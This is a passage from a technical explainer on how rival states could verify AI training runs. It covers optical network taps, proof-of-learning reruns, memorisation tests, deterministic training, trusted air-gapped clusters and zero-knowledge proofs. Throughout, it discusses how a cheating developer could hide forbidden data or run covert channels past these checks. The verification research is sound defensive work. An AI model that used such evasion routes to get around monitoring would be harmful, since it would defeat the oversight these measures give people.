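6. Months later, the verifier picks that stretch at random. The prover has to supply the batch, the earlier weights, the code and the settings to a small group of sealed computers, which check the hashes and rerun the step.

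If the prover can't produce data that matches the hashes, it fails the check outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault.

Unlike an ordinary commitment, these hashes come from the cable that fed the chips, so the prover can't substitute a harmless batch afterwards.

The tap's record could also let a verifier check all the declared text with little computation. Olmo 3's training text takes up about 22 terabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second could compare all of it with the record in about six hours. Checking the text by rerunning training steps would take far more computation. The biothreat text used by O'Brien and colleagues would fill only about 38 of the run's roughly 690,000 steps. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 38, the verifier would have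 to rerun about 52,000 steps chosen at random, nearly 8% of the run.

Checking only the hashes would still miss some data. Data that a model generates during reinforcement learning might never pass through a tap. A prover could also hide forbidden text inside another file. The verifier would then have to find the text in that file, or rerun the right step and discover that the declared data did not produce the declared weights.

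Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional addition. The verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data the prover says is in a machine's memory, such as the weights of the declared model, and times the reply. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The verifier could also fill the memory with random numbers and check that they are all there, which would leave no room for a hidden model. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

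### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

In this design, each side relies only on its own computers, and the shared parts contain no chips. The most important shared part is the optical splitter. Inspectors from both sides can examine one under a microscope, and it has no software to corrupt. The verifier made the tap, so it can trust it. The prover sees every bit the tap sends and can recalculate every hash, so it can check the tap without having to trust it.

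Secrets could also leak in subtler ways, such as through slight changes in the timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment would convert the outgoing signal into electricity and then back into new light. Another splitter would send a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's device, which could confirm that the prover hadn't altered any hashes.

Some numbers in data packet headers are supposed to be random, and a cheater could also use these to carry a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device at the edge of the data centre that overwrites these numbers. If either side chose the replacements alone, it could hide its own message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers, and the device derives the replacements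 from both.

The claim that no shared chip is necessary seems sound in principle, but verification without one relies much more on physical security. Guards, cameras and inspectors have to make sure nobody bypasses the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication with the AI chips. Otherwise, a prover might send data by radio or through the power lines.

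Cankaya considers keeping such hidden channels below kilobits a second much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a secret model the size of Olmo 3 would take about 16 years, but the biothreat text could enter in under four months, or sooner if the prover compressed it. The text could enter even more easily through ordinary uploads, and Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on what people can hide in them. The design is therefore better at stopping a secret model from leaving than at keeping out a small amount of forbidden text.

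### Costs, tests and missing parts

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants technicians to be able to install it within weeks or months using existing technology. In the separate study of taps, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add under 0.01% to its cost, those on the storage network about 0.3–0.5%, and those on the compute network 0.2–1.5%, for a total of roughly 0.5–2%. On these figures the 10% target looks achievable, but the 1% target is doubtful, especially since guards, enclosures and the sealed computers would cost extra.

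Much of the hardware for network taps already exists. For example, the German stock exchange has used 60 specialised devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. But taps used to verify AI models would also have to be secure against a hostile government that owns the building they are in, which a stock exchange's taps don't.

The most relevant tests from 2026 concern the type of work chips do rather than its content. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* showed through experiments on AI chips that bandwidth limits can separate training from question answering, as Scher and Thiergart had calculated. The engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. The company has also begun to test memory wiping and is studying optical taps.

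*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a related design for checking a model's answers. All traffic passes through a device that records encrypted commitments to it. The verifier then picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the prover has to hide the results of secret work in the output.

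Several parts of the MIRI design don't exist yet. A treaty would probably require the device that overwrites packet headers to use simple, fixed circuits, and nobody has built such a version. The closest working version is a reprogrammed commercial switch. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate their edge device. Engineers also need to find out whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest links to work reliably, and to develop enclosures and power-line filters that factories can mass-produce.

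It is also unclear how much of a real data centre's traffic a prover could explain. Besides training data and the model's answers, the cables carry software updates, remote logins and equipment readings, and any of these could hide a message. Cankaya recommends starting with a small pilot that covers only question answering, so a test on a real training run would come later.

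## Did the declared data and code produce the declared model?

Once a chip or a network tap records a file's hash, the prover can no longer swap the file. Verifiers must still test whether training on the declared data with the declared code produces the declared weights. A government that repeated every developer's whole run and compared the results would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Shavit adds that even an honest rerun would not produce exactly the same result. Verifiers therefore need tests that repeat only a small part of the work but are still likely to catch a false record.

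### Rerunning parts of the history

The basic method was meant for disputes over ownership. A thief who copies a finished model can claim to have trained it, and the weights alone don't settle the matter. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a record of training that a thief could not invent more cheaply than by doing the training again. It works in four steps:

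1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also notes the settings and which data each step used, with a hash of that data.
2. The verifier checks that the first checkpoint consists of fresh random numbers, or that it comes from an earlier model with its own proof.
3. The verifier picks some of the stretches between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it loads the earlier checkpoint and trains on the recorded data.
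4. The verifier measures how far the result is from the prover's later checkpoint, and accepts the stretch if the distance is within an agreed tolerance.

In the original scheme, the verifier checks the stretches in which the weights changed most, because an invented record is likely to contain unusual jumps. A verifier can also choose stretches at random, so the prover can't predict which parts of the record will be checked.

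Jia and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes over 50,000 small images. They measured the error in a rerun as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. Rerunning a single step of ResNet-20 gave an error of about 0.1%. When they reran all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the error was about 95%, so the rerun ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

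Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic cause this, and they accumulate from step to step. The verifier therefore has to restart regularly from the prover's checkpoints. Saving one checkpoint per pass over the data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below the yardstick.

The second step in the list also suggests how to handle post-training. The prover can link the finished model's history to the base model's, and so on back to random weights. Errors add up along the chain, so if an honest prover passes the test for each link with 99% probability, it passes a chain of five links with about 95% probability.

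### How many stretches must the verifier rerun?

Suppose a prover divides its run into 1,000 stretches and the verifier reruns 60 of them at random. If 5% of the stretches are false, and a rerun always exposes a false one, the chance of catching the prover is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only one of the 1,000 stretches is false, a verifier who reruns 60 of them has a 6% chance of catching it. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to rerun 950 stretches, nearly the whole run.

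Each stretch of Olmo 3's main run would contain about 690 steps and 5.5 billion tokens. The biothreat text that O'Brien and colleagues used would take up about 38 steps, so it would fit easily into one stretch. Like random samples of documents, random reruns therefore work well for checking rules on a large share of the data but poorly for checking bans on a small collection.

Rerunning 6% of Olmo 3's training would occupy 64 H100 chips for more than five weeks. The verifier can reduce this by asking for shorter stretches, because the chance of detection depends on how many stretches it samples and what share of all stretches is false, not on how long they are. Rerunning 60 of 100,000 stretches would have about a 95% chance of exposing a record that is 5% false, and would take 0.06% of the original computation. But the prover would have to save 100,000 checkpoints. At about ten bytes per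 weight, including the optimiser's running averages, each checkpoint would take 320 gigabytes and the whole set 32 petabytes.

When choosing which parts of training to rerun, a verifier should pick more from the end. Models gradually forget individual texts, so a cheater has a reason to put forbidden material late in training.

### Proof of training data

A thief gains little by spending more on a false record than the model cost to train, but a state that wants to hide a forbidden dataset may be willing to do so. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a harder problem, called proof-of-training-data.

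In their notation, the prover trains on a dataset D* and ends up with weights W*. It then gives the verifier a transcript

T = {D, M, W₀, W₁, …, W*},

where D is the dataset it says it used, M contains everything else needed to repeat the run (architecture, optimiser, loss function, random seeds), and the rest are checkpoints. A valid protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

- If the transcript is true, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
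- If D differs from D*, the verifier rejects the transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible amount of computing the prover spent on inventing it.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues offer a set of practical tests but don't claim that they meet this definition. They focus on transcripts that are false about a substantial share of the data, because any test that uses much less compute than full retraining will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents.

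The tests have to establish what the paper calls faithfulness and uniqueness. A transcript is faithful if training on the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next. It is unique if the prover could not have found a different dataset that leads to the same final weights. Faithfulness is not enough on its own, because a prover could declare the finished model as its "random" starting weights, followed by a little harmless training. Every rerun would then succeed, even though the declaration left out the real training.

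Rerunning a stretch tests faithfulness. If Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result and Wᵢ the prover's checkpoint, the error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

which is the gap between the two results divided by how far the weights moved during the stretch. If the weights moved 10 units in both cases and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The tolerance has to be large enough to allow for hardware noise, but small enough to expose false data.

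### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

To make a transcript unique, Choi and colleagues take two choices away from the prover: the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, which the prover has to calculate from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose in order to run several experiments on the same data. Public procedures then turn the seed into starting weights and a shuffled order. The verifier can repeat this calculation with only the hashes of the documents.

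If the prover changes one letter in one document, the seed changes, and so do every starting weight and the position of almost every document. This makes it very hard to work backwards from a finished model to a false dataset. To push the weights in a chosen direction, a forger needs to know what they are when a document enters training, but it can't know that until it has fixed the dataset.

A forger could still try one seed after another, hoping that one leads to the desired weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap positions, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of only 20 units has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, equivalent arrangements, and training from random weights is equally likely to end in any of them. Choi and colleagues assume that these end points lie far apart, which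 isn't true of very simple models, and they leave open exactly when the argument holds.

### Testing what the model has just memorised

The verifier can rerun only a few stretches, so it needs a cheaper test for all the others. Choi and colleagues found one in a side effect of training. For a short time after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it has never processed. They measure this with the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better:

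M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on text d).

The held-out texts are the last ones in the shuffled order, which the prover has to leave out of training. The more useful quantity is the jump in M from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the average loss on held-out texts is 3.0 at two checkpoints, while the loss on one article falls from 3.0 to 2.9. The article's loss fell by 0.1 more than the average, which suggests that the model trained on the article between the two checkpoints.

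One article is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. To check the declared order, it finds the median jump for texts from the whole dataset, then counts how many texts from the declared stretch exceed that median. If the declared order were false, about half would exceed it, and the probability of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would be about one in 25,000.

The same measurements limit how much of the declared data the prover could have skipped. The verifier sets a threshold so that, say, 10% of held-out texts have a jump below it. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold. The share the prover skipped can then be at most about

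λ = (share of declared texts below the threshold) ÷ (share of held-out texts below it).

If 2% of the declared texts fall below the threshold, the prover skipped at most about 20% of the declared texts. This limit could be especially useful for checking compliance with a rule that requires safety training, because the likely violation is leaving data out.

Calculating losses takes much less compute than training. With a sample of 1% of the data from every stretch, these tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any reruns.

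### What the 2023 experiments found

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on four Nvidia A40 chips with 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They also analysed published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because Pythia's developers had released the exact order of the training data.

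In GPT-2, the jump was largest at the checkpoint immediately after each stretch. The effect was stronger in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training in the smallest Pythia model but was still visible in the largest, even with 0.1% of the data. The limit on skipped data was also tight for every model except the smallest. It was about 5% for an honest record of the billion-weight Pythia model, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints.

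The tests also detected records that joined two different runs. The weights changed unusually sharply where the runs met, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the data declared before that point. Checkpoints made by averaging two others hid the sharp change, but they lacked the normal signs of memorisation.

Undeclared extra data was harder to detect. The memorisation test missed it, because the verifier can't test texts it doesn't have. Reruns exposed it when the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code from another source to a single stretch of GPT-2's training. The weights also changed more in that stretch than in neighbouring ones, so the verifier could tell which stretch to check.

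The biothreat text would make up about 5% of one of Olmo 3's 1,000 stretches, so rerunning the right stretch might well expose it. But the change in the weights might be too small to show which stretch to rerun, and a prover could hide the change by leaving out an equal amount of declared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data in a few stretches. They also warn that a prover might combine several tricks, or hide large changes by using a lower learning rate than it declared.

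### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store most numbers in a model to a few significant digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits each long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the order of addition is the main source of the differences between chips' results.

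If honest reruns matched exactly, rerunning a stretch of training would expose even one undeclared document in it. Because they don't, a prover could hide small additions in the noise. Suppose a prover spread the biothreat text evenly over Olmo 3's run. Each of the 1,000 stretches would contain one undeclared token for every 18,000 declared ones. Every rerun would then cover a falsely declared stretch, but it would reveal the text only if the effect stood out from the noise. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was one part in 32, more than 500 times as large.

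Baker and colleagues describe two ways to deal with the noise. The verifier can measure how much honest reruns vary and look for larger deviations, or engineers can remove the variation, though this may have considerable drawbacks. Jia and colleagues tried the second approach in 2021 by switching on the "deterministic" mode of PyTorch, a standard software library. This mode cut the error over a whole run by roughly 40% for ResNet-20 but didn't help for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

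Engineers can now rewrite a chip's low-level programs to always add numbers in the same order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that this slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. It also reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for large models, because a company at the frontier accepted the loss of speed for its own purposes.

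Determinism in this sense usually means that the same machine gives the same result twice, but a rival may have different machines. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips round slightly differently, so *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that exact repetition requires everyone to use the same type of chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) removes that requirement for the most important operation, matrix multiplication, by reproducing Nvidia chips' results bit for bit on ordinary processors. It succeeded in every test on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The developer doesn't have to change its software, and the verifier only needs to know which chip did the work. This solves only part of the problem, because a complete training step also includes other operations and the exchange of results between chips.

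### Tests on larger models

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can repeat exactly on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 600 times as much as the GPT-2 experiment.

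Gensyn's software fixes the order of every sum, including those that combine results from different chips. It treats extremely small numbers as zero on all hardware, because Apple's chips do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, not on how the chips divide the work, and the order of the data doesn't depend on the number of chips. An auditor can therefore redo the work of all 48 chips, one after another, on a single Nvidia chip, Apple chip or ordinary processor, and check that the result has the published hash.

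The run took 80,957 steps and restarted several times because of engineering problems. After each restart, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes, which gave the method a practical test. One H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat everything, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors check different steps. This suits a public model, but for a secret one the verifier would have to do all the work on a small trusted cluster.

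On six servers, ordinary software processed about five times as many tokens per second as Gensyn's exact version, and nearly seven times as many when Gensyn's version also hashed the model's full state at every step, as it did in the real run. These figures understate the slowdown from exactness, because Gensyn saved time by using less precise 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. At the same precision as the ordinary software, the exact version was almost nine times slower. No frontier developer would willingly accept that. If both sides can use the same type of chip, a deterministic system like DeepSeek's may be enough, and it should slow training far less.

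In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tried to make checks practical for ordinary use by reducing the computation and storage they require. At every update, their software reduces the weights to a much smaller fingerprint and hashes it together with the data and the optimiser's state. It links each record to the one before, so the prover can't remove or replace one unnoticed. The software also repeats a random 1% of updates while training continues, which avoids storing thousands of full checkpoints. The verifier can check the resulting certificate on a single processor core.

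The researchers tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When they split training between two chips, the checking added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. The chips can do some of the checking while they communicate with each other. The system detected skipped, replaced and added data, whereas the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues mostly missed added data. In another test, the researchers tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the system caught every attempt.

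Their additions were spread evenly over the run, though, which makes them easiest for random checks to catch. If the software repeats 1% of updates, the chance of detection reaches 95% only when a cheater falsifies about 300 updates. For the 38 updates that the biothreat text would need in Olmo 3's run, the chance is about 32%. That is much better than the 6% in the earlier example, but still not a strong deterrent.

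The design also relies on disguised software on the prover's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the prover can't copy or alter this software, which may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard. That assumption is less safe for a government with full control of the hardware, so states would need independent evidence, such as hashes from a network tap.

| Study | Largest model | What the verifier compares | Added cost |
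|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, an image classifier | Reruns, within a tolerance | The reruns |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | Memorisation in every stretch, plus some reruns | 1.3% of training compute, plus the reruns |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | A fingerprint of every update, plus repeats of 1% | Up to 19% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | Exact hashes of any step | Training 5 to 7 times slower |

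Olmo 3 took nearly 300 times as much compute to train as Open-1B, and Grok 4 took about 130,000 times as much. The memorisation test seems to work better on larger models, and the mathematics of sampling gets no worse with size. But the engineering gets harder, because frontier runs use thousands of times as many chips, all of which would have to combine their results in a repeatable order.

The verifier also needs hardware that can run the model. If re-running even one stretch of training takes too much compute for the verifier, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover re-run it on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier could then choose a shorter stretch within it, and the two sides could repeat this until the stretch is short enough to check.

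### When the model writes its own data

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, favouring those with high scores. Those answers don't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't fix their order in advance or hash them beforehand, as Shavit's scheme requires. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover this kind of training.

A proposed partial solution for data that arrives in instalments is to calculate a new seed from each instalment. This works if each one is large enough that the prover can't try different orders until it finds one that suits it. But in reinforcement learning, the prover also knows the current weights when the new data appears. It could choose prompts or discard answers to push the model in a particular direction, which the fixed order is supposed to prevent.

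Reruns are also more difficult because a model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If a rounding difference changes one token, everything after it may change. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, in which changing the type of chip, the number of chips or the batch size altered accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of answers by thousands of tokens. Developers also commonly use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two programs can give different probabilities for the same token, and the size of the update depends on the ratio between such probabilities.

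The prover could save all the generated answers and their scores, and the verifier could then treat them as ordinary training data when it reruns an update. The verifier would also have to check that the declared checkpoint produced those answers, by regenerating a random sample from the same prompts and random seeds. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove hardware randomness from answer generation at low cost, so this check may be easier than reproducing training exactly. If a test program or another AI model produced the scores, the verifier would need that program or model too.

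Even then, a prover might have selected the prompts or answers to serve a hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the procedure that generated the data couldn't easily be used this way, but don't offer a tested method. Without one, a verifier can be much more confident about a model's pre-training than about its reinforcement learning.

### What a rerun reveals about architecture

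To rerun part of a training run, the verifier needs the complete training recipe. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart expect partial reruns to verify practically every property of the run, including the architecture and hyperparameters. Checking compliance with a rule on architecture therefore needs no separate experiment.

The checkpoint has to match the number and size of the layers that the declared code builds. The declared connections have to be right too, because they determine how training changes each weight. A rerun could therefore expose a prover who declares 64 layers but secretly sends every token through them twice, which a network tap could hardly detect. The weights would fit the declared network, but a rerun that uses the layers once would compute different updates, and after a few hundred steps its weights should differ clearly from the prover's.

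Once the rerun has confirmed the code, a program can check the code against the rule, as with a workload certificate. The same applies to rules on training methods. If a treaty banned rewards or penalties based on a model's written reasoning, the verifier would also have to rerun the code that calculates the scores.

A false declaration about the design would normally show up in every stretch of training, so rerunning one stretch might be enough to expose it. That rerun could miss a design change made only in a short final phase, which is another reason to look closely at the end of the run.

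All this assumes that the declared code really trains the model. A dishonest program might merely appear to train while it loads weights that the prover prepared in advance. Baker and colleagues propose to require a fixed structure as a defence. One function would calculate the loss from the data and the current weights, another would work out the gradients, and a third would update the weights:

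Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ),

where the g's are the gradients so far and u is a simple rule, perhaps short enough to fit into 10,000 characters of code. The verifier would run each function in isolation and connect them itself. It could also replace the prover's gradient function with its own, because the correct gradients follow mathematically from the loss. The only part with much room for tricks would then be the code for the network and its loss, which people or AI models could inspect more thoroughly. Developers might have to prepare a second, slower version of their code in this form, and the verifier would check that both versions give nearly the same results.

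A confirmed training history, like a certificate for a training run, doesn't show how the developer runs the finished model. The program that answers users might, for instance, pass some questions to a different model. Baker and colleagues would check this by regenerating a random sample of recorded answers with the declared weights and code. The developer would have to keep records of what its users asked, which raises privacy problems that training data mostly doesn't.

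## How can a rule be tested on secret data and code?

A confirmed history shows that a developer trained its model on the files it declared, but those files may still break the rules. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe a prototype that uses a security chip most servers already contain to tie a fine-tuned model to the exact code and data behind it. Like any workload certificate, the one it produces doesn't show what the data contains, and the project had not yet tried to detect poisoned datasets. A rival state acting as verifier would not be given the prover's data, and even with access to it, would need a reliable way to decide whether the data follows a rule.

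### Trusted clusters

A trusted cluster lets the verifier test secret files without taking them away. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, because it mainly fears a rigged result. The prover's main worry is theft, so it controls the surrounding room and every way out. It can look for hidden cables, block radio signals with a metal enclosure, watch the operators' screens and search the operators for storage devices when they leave. Somebody might still bribe a guard, but the prover already runs that risk in its own data centres.

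The cluster may take in the whole training set, but it should release only a few bits, ideally a single "pass" or "fail". A thousand such results carry at most 125 bytes. That is far too little to steal Olmo 3's weights, which take up 64 gigabytes, but enough to leak the number of layers, the learning rate and a few other valuable settings. If the prover knows the test in advance, it can work out the right answer itself and check that nothing else has left the cluster.

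One bit is not very helpful when the answer is "fail" and the verifier wants to know why. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of tester:

- A fixed program is the easiest to keep confidential, but its programmers have to foresee every situation.
- Human inspectors can follow up on what they find, but they can't forget it afterwards. They would have to see very little, or volunteer to live in isolation.
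- An AI agent can also follow up, and the two sides can wipe its memory when it has finished. The main question is whether it could withstand a prover who is trying to fool it.

The verifier also has to choose its chips carefully, because it may want to repeat a training step on the same type of chip as the prover, which a company in the prover's country may have designed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's own chips, so that the verifier can compare the results. Imitating an AI chip in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real one, according to an expert they interviewed. A simple text search avoids the problem because it doesn't need AI chips.

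### Three computers behind an air gap

Cankaya would put the tests inside the prover's data centre so the secrets never leave the building. There would be at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would be air-gapped, meaning they have no ordinary network connection. Optical splitters would give every cluster the same inputs. The verifier's requests would arrive through a one-way link with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other.

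Each cluster runs the same test, and the answer is released only if all three agree. If the verifier's machine added stolen data to its answer, or the prover's machine falsely reported "pass", the two machines' answers would not match. A machine could still be rigged to leak one bit by causing a fault, since a missing answer also conveys information, so Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate.

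The trusted part of each cluster can be very simple, because it passes the heavy calculations to a fast, untrusted AI chip. It doesn't give that chip the result the prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't just return the expected number. Everything might fit into three server racks, which guards could protect much more strictly than a whole data centre. This protection would be necessary because the machines would handle weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter.

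In nuclear arms control, a system called CIVET analysed radiation readings from warheads and showed inspectors only "go" or "no-go". It ran on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, with software they had developed together. This is good evidence that rivals can design a test that keeps the data secret, but a radiation reading is tiny compared with Olmo 3's 22 terabytes of text, and checking it takes a much shorter program.

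A small cluster may not have enough memory for a frontier model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve this by dividing training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, and recording the values at the edges of each block. A protected area of an ordinary processor then reruns one block at a time and reports only whether it passed the check. They designed the system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, and they assume that the protected area is secure. Rival states couldn't assume that, but they could rerun training block by block in a cluster that both sides guard.

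### How zero-knowledge proofs work

Zero-knowledge proofs would make the guarded room unnecessary. The prover would do all the calculations on its own machines and send the verifier a mathematical proof that the result is correct. Cankaya treats this as a second plan, in case the amount of computation the proofs require falls far enough.

The prover rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers, then commits to the secret values in them, including data, weights and intermediate results. The verifier checks the equations at a few random points instead of one by one. Most provers for large language models use a method called sumcheck, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains. Suppose the prover claims that about a billion products, such as those in a large matrix multiplication, add up to *v*.

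1. The prover sends a short formula *g*, such as a quadratic. It says that *g*(0) is the total of the first half of the products and *g*(1) the total of the second half.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *v*. It then picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to show that *g*(*r*) is correct, which is a claim about a sum with half as many terms.
3. They repeat this. After 30 rounds only one term is left, and the verifier checks it against the commitments.

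If *v* is false, the prover has to send a false formula. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and *r* can be any of about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so the value at *r* will almost certainly be false too. The prover then has to defend a new false claim in every round, until the verifier checks the last one against the commitments and finds that it is false. Other techniques hide the secret values, so the verifier learns only that the equations hold.

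Such proofs could cover both the training and the test. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that they belong to a genuine training run. Auditors can later ask questions about the dataset and weights, such as how many documents contain a listed sequence, and the developer proves its answers are true.

### How far are the proofs from frontier training?

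The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. AI chips work with short, rounded numbers, while many proofs need 256-bit whole numbers, and the prover has to account for every intermediate value. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights. Olmo 3 has about 3,200 times as many weights. Proving times vary a lot between systems, though. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) mentions one that needed less than a second per update for a different network with 10 million weights.

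For large language models, researchers have so far proved only LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122–249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When they ran it themselves on a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens of text, proving a step took 327 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives 16.8–31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported. Their overview of existing systems includes no proof of a complete training run of a large language model.

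If the 1,000-fold overhead also applied to full training, proving Olmo 3's main run would keep its 1,024 chips busy for about 110 years, and Grok 4 took nearly 500 times as much compute to train. The overhead for full training is probably higher, because LoRA provers save work by reusing one commitment to the unchanged weights.

Proofs look much more practical if the verifier checks only a random sample of updates. As with reruns, checking 60 updates gives a 95% chance of exposing a record in which 5% of updates are false. Olmo 3's run had about 690,000 updates, so even if proving an update took 1,000 times as much compute as running it, 60 proofs would take only about 9% of the run's original compute. The prover would also have to commit to the weights before learning which updates the verifier would choose. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the kind of commitment their proofs need took 124–142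 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, one chip would need more than an hour for a model of Olmo 3's size.

Liang and colleagues prove a test result instead of the training itself, which takes less computation. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The estimated proving time is 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, however long the training took. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not timings of complete proofs.

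An auditor could use this method to test whether a model predicts a listed genome suspiciously well. But a normal score wouldn't prove that the genome was absent from the training data, and the developer would see which genomes the auditor had chosen. Proofs about the ordinary use of a model are more advanced than proofs of training. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), for example, covers randomly chosen parts of one run of a model with 70 billion weights.

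According to Cankaya, standard proof systems hide a model's weights but require its architecture to be public, because the equations depend on it. This makes them awkward for testing a rule on secret architectures. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for convolutional networks, an older type common in image recognition. Proofs also work with whole numbers, so they usually cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chips run. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside a proof at this scale.

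Proofs about the data alone may become practical sooner. Xia and colleagues cite a basic proof about 1.1 gigabytes of data that took 463 seconds on a server processor. At that speed, a hundred servers could process Olmo 3's training text in about a day, although proving the result of a search would take longer.

### Tests for data

A search for forbidden material won't work if the prover has disguised it, so Baker and colleagues propose four general checks for disguised data.

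The first method, borrowed from codebreaking, uses a program to count how often each token occurs and compare the result with ordinary text, code or whatever the prover says the file contains. A genome in its usual notation stands out because it uses only four letters. A crude code that replaced each letter with an English word would also stand out, because the same few words would keep recurring. A better code, however, could imitate the statistics of ordinary text.

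The prover can also show where a random sample of its documents came from. It might point to their position in a well-known public dataset, name the company that supplied them, or hand over the program that generated them. But an accomplice could plant a hidden message on a website before somebody collects its pages for a public dataset. Allowing only old datasets would make this attack impractically slow, but would leave the model with less information about recent events.

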